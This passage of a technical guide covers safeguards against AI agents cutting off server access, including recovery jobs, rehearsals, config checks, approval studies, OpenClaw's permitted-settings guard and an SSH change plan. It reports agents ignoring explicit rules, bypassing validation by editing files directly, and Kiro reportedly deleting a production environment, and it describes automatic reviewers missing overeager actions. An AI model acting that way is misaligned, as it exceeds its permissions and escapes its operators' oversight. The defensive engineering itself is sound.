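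An operator can also give the agent a fixed recovery job instead of the credentials. The job runs with its own permissions, and the agent can only start it. AWS has ready-made jobs of this kind, called runbooks. One runbook in AWS's *How do I turn on the EC2 Serial Console* prepares a Windows server for console access. If the server has stopped, the runbook makes the changes offline through a temporary machine. An operator could write a similar job that restores the saved firewall and SSH settings of one named server. The agent could then undo a typical lockout but could not delete a disk or read a password.

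Giving the agent the console password is reasonable on a test server with no valuable data, since the worst outcome is a rebuild. A fixed recovery job is better for a server that holds customers' data, and only people should hold the credentials that can delete disks, backups or accounts. A fixed job does not cover faults its author did not foresee, so somebody still needs access to the console.

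### Rehearsing a recovery

Operators seldom use their recovery channels, so a fault in one can go unnoticed until an emergency. In the accounts described earlier, one owner opened the console but did not know the root password, and another spent an hour on a console that garbled input from a French keyboard. Either owner could have found the problem in a few minutes by testing the console beforehand.

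AWS's own Linux images come without a user who can log in by password, because customers normally use SSH keys. To repair a server through the serial console, a customer must allow the console for the account in that region, give a user permission to open it, and set a password on each server. Setting the password normally requires a working login, so a customer who hasn't done it before a lockout has to stop the server and set the password through a rescue machine.

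That repair can leave a security problem behind, because AWS's instructions for the rescue machine include changing sshd's configuration to allow root logins. The console does not use sshd and so does not need this change, which the operator should reverse once the server is running again.

A useful rehearsal starts with a real lockout on a spare server that has the same settings as the important ones. Someone blocks SSH in the firewall, and the person who would be on call repairs the server using only the written instructions. That person should:

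- work from a computer and an internet connection outside the company's network
- log in to the provider without the company's usual login service or email
- type the real console password, including any symbols that move between keyboard layouts
- obtain root rights and restore the firewall and SSH settings
- reboot with the console open and reach the boot menu in time
- attach the disk to another machine, repair a file there and move the disk back
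- restore a backup and check that it contains recent data
- find the provider's emergency contact and confirm that it works.

Moving the disk also shows the effects of stopping the server, such as whether its public address changes. If it does, other systems may keep trying the old address after the repair has succeeded. To estimate how long a fleet would take to repair, the operator should time the repair of a few servers and multiply the average by the number of servers, then check how many people could work at once and whether the provider limits the number of requests.

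If the operator expects to rely on an agent in an emergency, the agent can take part in the recovery test. The operator should then check whether the agent can start the recovery job while locked out, and whether it can still find any credentials it is not supposed to have. A search of the files the agent could read might have found the PocketOS token.

The operator should repeat the rehearsal when someone with the passwords leaves, or when the login service, the provider or the server image changes. A new image deserves particular attention because it may lack the console password and boot settings that someone added to the old servers by hand.

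## Checking changes and limiting what agents may alter

Timed rollback and recovery channels help after a change has cut off access, but an operator can also try to stop such a change before it takes effect. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples from cases described earlier. Its judgements are inferences, because the published tests do not compare how well these safeguards prevent lockouts.

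| Safeguard | A lockout it would probably have prevented | A lockout it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | The server audit, if the agent had obeyed | An agent loosens the permissions on a home directory, unaware that this disables a key |
| Syntax check | The failure of sshd in the server audit | A valid SSH file admits nobody |
| Check of effective settings | An agent deletes the last key in the false belief that passwords still work | An agent turns off passwords when nobody has a working key |
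| Trial on a copy | A firewall admits the wrong port | Datadog's machines lose their routes, if the copy has only just started |
| Staged rollout | Most of the CrowdStrike crashes | Any lockout on an operator's only server |
| Human approval | The unapproved changes in the server audit | A firewall rule looks right but admits the wrong port |
| Permissions that exclude access settings | The failure of Shlegeris's desktop | An OpenClaw agent enters a model name that does not exist |

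Where human approval belongs in this order is debatable. A careful reviewer can catch faults that no program checks for, but in the studies described below, people often approved dangerous actions.

### Written instructions

The easiest safeguard to set up is a rule in the agent's permanent instructions, such as the one against modifying SSH that the owner added after the server audit. It works only if the agent still has the rule in its context and follows it.

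*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and classifies the causes. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context when the software shortened the record of a long session (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that was missing from its context. Like other incident counts, these do not show how often agents follow instructions.

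Giving an agent the reason for a rule may help. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, got much better results by explaining why an action would cause an outage than by only forbidding it, though the article gives no figures. The advice is plausible for lockouts because the reason often contains a fact the agent lacks. An agent that reads "keep port 2222 open, because we log in through it" learns which port SSH uses.

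### Syntax checks and effective settings

A syntax check is more dependable than an instruction if something other than the agent runs it. In the WhatsApp case, the agent bypassed OpenClaw's validation by editing the file directly. A check at restart catches a bad edit no matter how it was made.

Steinberger and merlin (2026) added this check to OpenClaw in March 2026. The commands that start or restart the gateway now read the configuration first and stop with an error message if it is invalid. If a restart command stops this way, the old gateway keeps running. When the gateway restarts within its own process and the new start fails, the process now stays alive and waits for another attempt instead of crashing. The agents are offline in that state, but the owner can correct the file and restart.

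The developers describe the check as "best-effort". If the check cannot read the configuration, the restart goes ahead. It can also reject a valid configuration that depends on values available only to the running service. The developers considered such a rejection safer than a crash.

A valid configuration file may still not do what its author intended. The tutorial *Harden SSH without locking yourself out* recommends putting SSH changes in a small separate file, `90-hardening.conf`, then checking the syntax with `sshd -t` and the resulting settings with `sshd -T`. The second check matters because sshd reads these files in alphabetical order, so a file whose name begins with 50 overrides one that begins with 90. An agent that checked only its own file could report that password logins were disabled while the server still accepted them.

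The corresponding check for a firewall is to compare its rules with the ports programs are listening on, which `ss -tln` lists. This would have revealed the mismatch between port 22 and port 2222.

### Trials on a copy and staged rollout

Testing a change on a copy of the server can reveal faults that automated checks don't cover. The operator copies the server's disk, starts the copy as a second machine, applies the change there and logs in from outside. The copy needs the same SSH port, accounts, keys and firewall rules as the original. It should run for a while before the change, because Datadog's fault appeared only on machines already in use. The operator should reboot it afterwards to expose errors in the saved settings. Unless the operator isolates the copy, it may run scheduled jobs or send emails a second time.

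Zhong and colleagues built a lighter version of this for files, called YoloFS. It holds back every file change an agent makes until the user accepts it, and the agent cannot accept its own changes. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so only the user's final review could have caught it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

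YoloFS would hold an agent's edit to the SSH configuration for review while sshd kept reading the original file. An agent that turned on a firewall could still lock itself out, because firewall rules take effect in the operating system's memory and YoloFS controls only files.

A staged rollout tries a change on a few live servers first, and which servers are chosen can matter more than how many. In the fleet described earlier, where 12% of servers listened on port 2222, a trial on ten random servers would have about a 72% chance of revealing the problem. An operator who first groups the servers by SSH port needs to try only two, one from each group.

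The first group also needs enough time, and preferably a reboot, before the rollout continues. Staging does not prevent the first lockout, and it cannot help when a single command affects everything at once, like the one that disconnected Facebook's backbone.

### The Kiro outage and Amazon's review rules

None of these checks covers whether a change should be made, which a person usually decides. Amazon tightened human review after a disputed outage in December 2025. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

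The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. By their account, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as their users, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool.

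Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The version of the statement in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* identifies the user as an AWS employee. Amazon said that the interruption was brief and extremely limited, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Afterwards it required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

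The two accounts largely agree about permissions. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have deleted the system. But someone has to write the deletion command into a script, whereas the agent in the Financial Times account chose to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes, so The Decoder's argument that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error is weak. Amazon has not published its internal analysis and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot determine what Kiro did. Neither account mentions a loss of management access.

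Peer review addresses the problem on either version of events, because a second person could have questioned the deletion or the role. The company's later rules are harder to establish:

- In March 2026, the Financial Times reported an internal email that required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* covers the report. Amazon denied that such a requirement existed, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*.
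- NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews and written documentation for each change.
- In November 2026, Amazon revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use, as reported by Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*.

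The denial and the two-review rule are compatible if the rule covers every change to those systems, whether a person or a tool wrote it. In its post on the March reports, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who looks only at the change can miss this kind of error. For example, a firewall rule for port 22 looks correct to anyone who has read the same outdated page.

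### How well people review an agent's actions

Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A language model acting as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

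The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real server. Anthropic also used the result to justify making the automatic reviewer its default. But commands that cause lockouts often look routine, so people may find them harder to spot than the obviously dangerous commands in this test.

Users of Amazon's Kiro approved 97.1% of permission requests in a one-week sample, and 13.4% of sessions began with approvals switched off, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026). In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure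 to keep working rather than trust in the agent.

One click can approve a whole class of commands. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user allows a text replacement in one file and tells the agent not to ask again about `sed -i`. Because that command can edit any text file, the same answer could also cover a later edit to the SSH configuration if the agent has root rights. *Options, Not Clicks* tests tying each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as one resource.

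Better prompts help, but not enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
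|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original rules and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information around the consequence helped, because the range of plausible values for the adjusted difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

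Most prompts in current products contain a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). As with the actions in that study, a command that causes a lockout often doesn't show what makes it dangerous. Someone who sees only `ufw --force enable` cannot tell whether it will cut off access. A useful prompt would add that sshd listens on port 2222 and that the firewall will admit only port 22.

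### Keeping approval for access settings

These results count most strongly against asking a person to approve every command. Brandwine makes the same distinction in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, which quotes him as saying that human review "isn’t necessarily the gold standard". Hembree reports that Brandwine expects people who approve actions repeatedly to do a good job at first, then an okay job, then a poor one. Amazon has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents that are more valuable when they run without interruption, but the Anthropic test supports him.

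An operator can require approval only for changes to the few settings that control access to the machine. If two of an agent's 200 daily commands affect the firewall, SSH or user accounts, asking about only those two removes 99% of the prompts. Kiro supports this with "always ask" rules, which send matching actions to a person. These rules take effect before its new automatic reviewer, which handles actions that no rule covers.

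Fewer prompts may not be enough, since the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. What the person reviews probably matters too. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent submits but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may need correction more often. Either way, a plan for an access change gives a reviewer something concrete to question, especially if it explains how to undo the change.

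An automatic reviewer can take over routine decisions, but it is particularly weak at catching lockouts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands. Withholding the output protects the reviewer from hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages, but it also means the reviewer may not have the port number sshd uses, even if the agent has just looked it up. The reviewer's default rules block actions that weaken security, but many lockouts come from changes meant to strengthen it.

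In an early test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenClaw's forbidden and permitted settings

If an agent lacks permission to change the settings that access to the machine depends on, a tired reviewer cannot approve such a change by mistake. The operator still has to identify those settings, and OpenClaw's developers got this wrong at first.

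To protect the owner's most important settings, the developers kept a list of settings that agents could not change through `config.patch` or a related command, `config.apply`. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), published on 25 April, identifies several that the list omitted, including the gateway's login and encryption settings, on which the owner's access can depend. Version 2026.4.20 fixed this by preventing agents from changing more settings.

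The longer list was still incomplete. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published ten days later, explains that the software gained settings faster than the developers added them to the list. Agents could still change network behaviour, how OpenClaw ran commands, and some of the owner's policy controls. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with a short one of permitted settings. Agents may now change only some prompt and model settings, and whether someone has to mention an agent before it replies.

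Both advisories concern an attacker who plants instructions for the agent, and neither reports a lockout. The same guard also stops an accidental change, because it checks only which setting the agent tries to alter.

The second design is safer because it blocks changes to new settings when the developers forget to update the list. Suppose a new version adds 30 settings, two of which affect access. If the list names forbidden settings, the agent can change all 30, and nobody may notice the omission until something breaks. The agent can change none of them if the list names permitted settings instead. The owner then has to make the 28 harmless changes by hand or wait for the developers to permit them, but the first refusal makes the omission obvious.

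The permitted list makes agents less useful. With it in place, `config.patch` would reject even the corrected setting in the WhatsApp case, and the owner would have to make the change. The list also leaves some risk because it permits changes to model settings, so an agent might still be able to enter a model name that does not exist.

The guard also covers only OpenClaw's own commands, not direct edits to the file. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in 77 of their reports, where a restriction on the agent's built-in tools did not apply to commands it ran in the shell. The operating system therefore also has to prevent the agent's account from writing to the file by any route.

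On a Linux server, the agent should have its own account without general root rights. The operator can use sudo to let it run a few exact commands as root, such as restarting one web application. A permitted command must not be able to start other commands, because a text editor or Python running as root gives the agent control of the whole machine. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of its command-line tool had created rules that let the agent run any code through an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing every command.

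Giving the agent a separate account also protects the operators' keys. Users control their own home directories, so an agent that works under an operator's account can disable that operator's key without root rights. With separate accounts, people can also tell from the logs whether the agent or the person who started it took an action. Amazon now gives its agents separate identities for this reason, according to Hembree.

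### A change plan for one SSH setting

Suppose an agent proposes to turn off password logins on a rented Ubuntu server. The operators share an account called `ops`, which has a key and can use sudo without typing a password. The change is a single line in a new file, `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/00-passwords.conf`:

```
PasswordAuthentication no
```

The name begins with 00 so that sshd reads this file before the others in the directory. The agent can submit or withdraw the proposal but has no root access. A change program on the server installs the file, and a test program on another computer holds a key for `ops`. The agent cannot read that key or alter either program.

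| Step | What happens | Who or what may stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | The agent submits the file and a list of accounts that have recently logged in with a password | Change program, if the file contains any other setting |
| 2. Test the key | The test program logs in as `ops` with the key and obtains root rights | Test program, if the login fails |
| 3. Try it on a copy | The change program installs the file on a copy of the server, and the test program logs in before and after a reboot | Test program, if either login fails |
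| 4. Approve | A person reads the plan and the test results, and logs in to the provider's console | The person, for any reason |
| 5. Start the timer | The change program schedules a job that will delete the file and restart sshd after five minutes | Change program, if the job is not in the queue |
| 6. Install and check | The change program installs the file and runs `sshd -t` and `sshd -T` | Change program, if it finds an error or an unexpected value |
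| 7. Reload and test | sshd loads the new setting, and the test program logs in again from outside | Test program, by leaving the timer running |
| 8. Confirm | The test program deletes the scheduled job over its new connection | The timer, if no confirmation arrives |

For steps 2, 3 and 7, the test program can use this command, with the copy's address in step 3:

```
ssh -o BatchMode=yes -o PreferredAuthentications=publickey \
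    -o ControlPath=none ops@server.example 'sudo -n true'
```

The options make the test fail if the key does not work, and they prevent SSH from reusing an old connection. The last part checks that `ops` can still get root rights.

The list in step 1 can reveal a problem that the login test would miss. The key for `ops` may work while a colleague or a backup program still logs in to another account with a password. The person approving the change can ask about each account on the list, which is more useful than judging a line of configuration. The plan should also state the consequences plainly: "After this change, nobody can log in over SSH with a password. If the test fails, the old setting returns within five minutes."

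Approval comes before the timer starts, so the person can take as long as they need. In step 7, after the key login succeeds, the test program tries to log in with a password. The server should refuse and name keys as the only accepted method. The password attempt comes second because sshd may count it as a failed login and start penalising the address.

If the key login fails in step 7, the test program just waits for the timer. The agent may then read the test results and propose a corrected file, which starts again at step 1. On a fleet, the change program would run steps 5 to 8 on one server of each kind, reboot those servers, and continue a day later unless a test fails or someone on the operations team stops the rollout.
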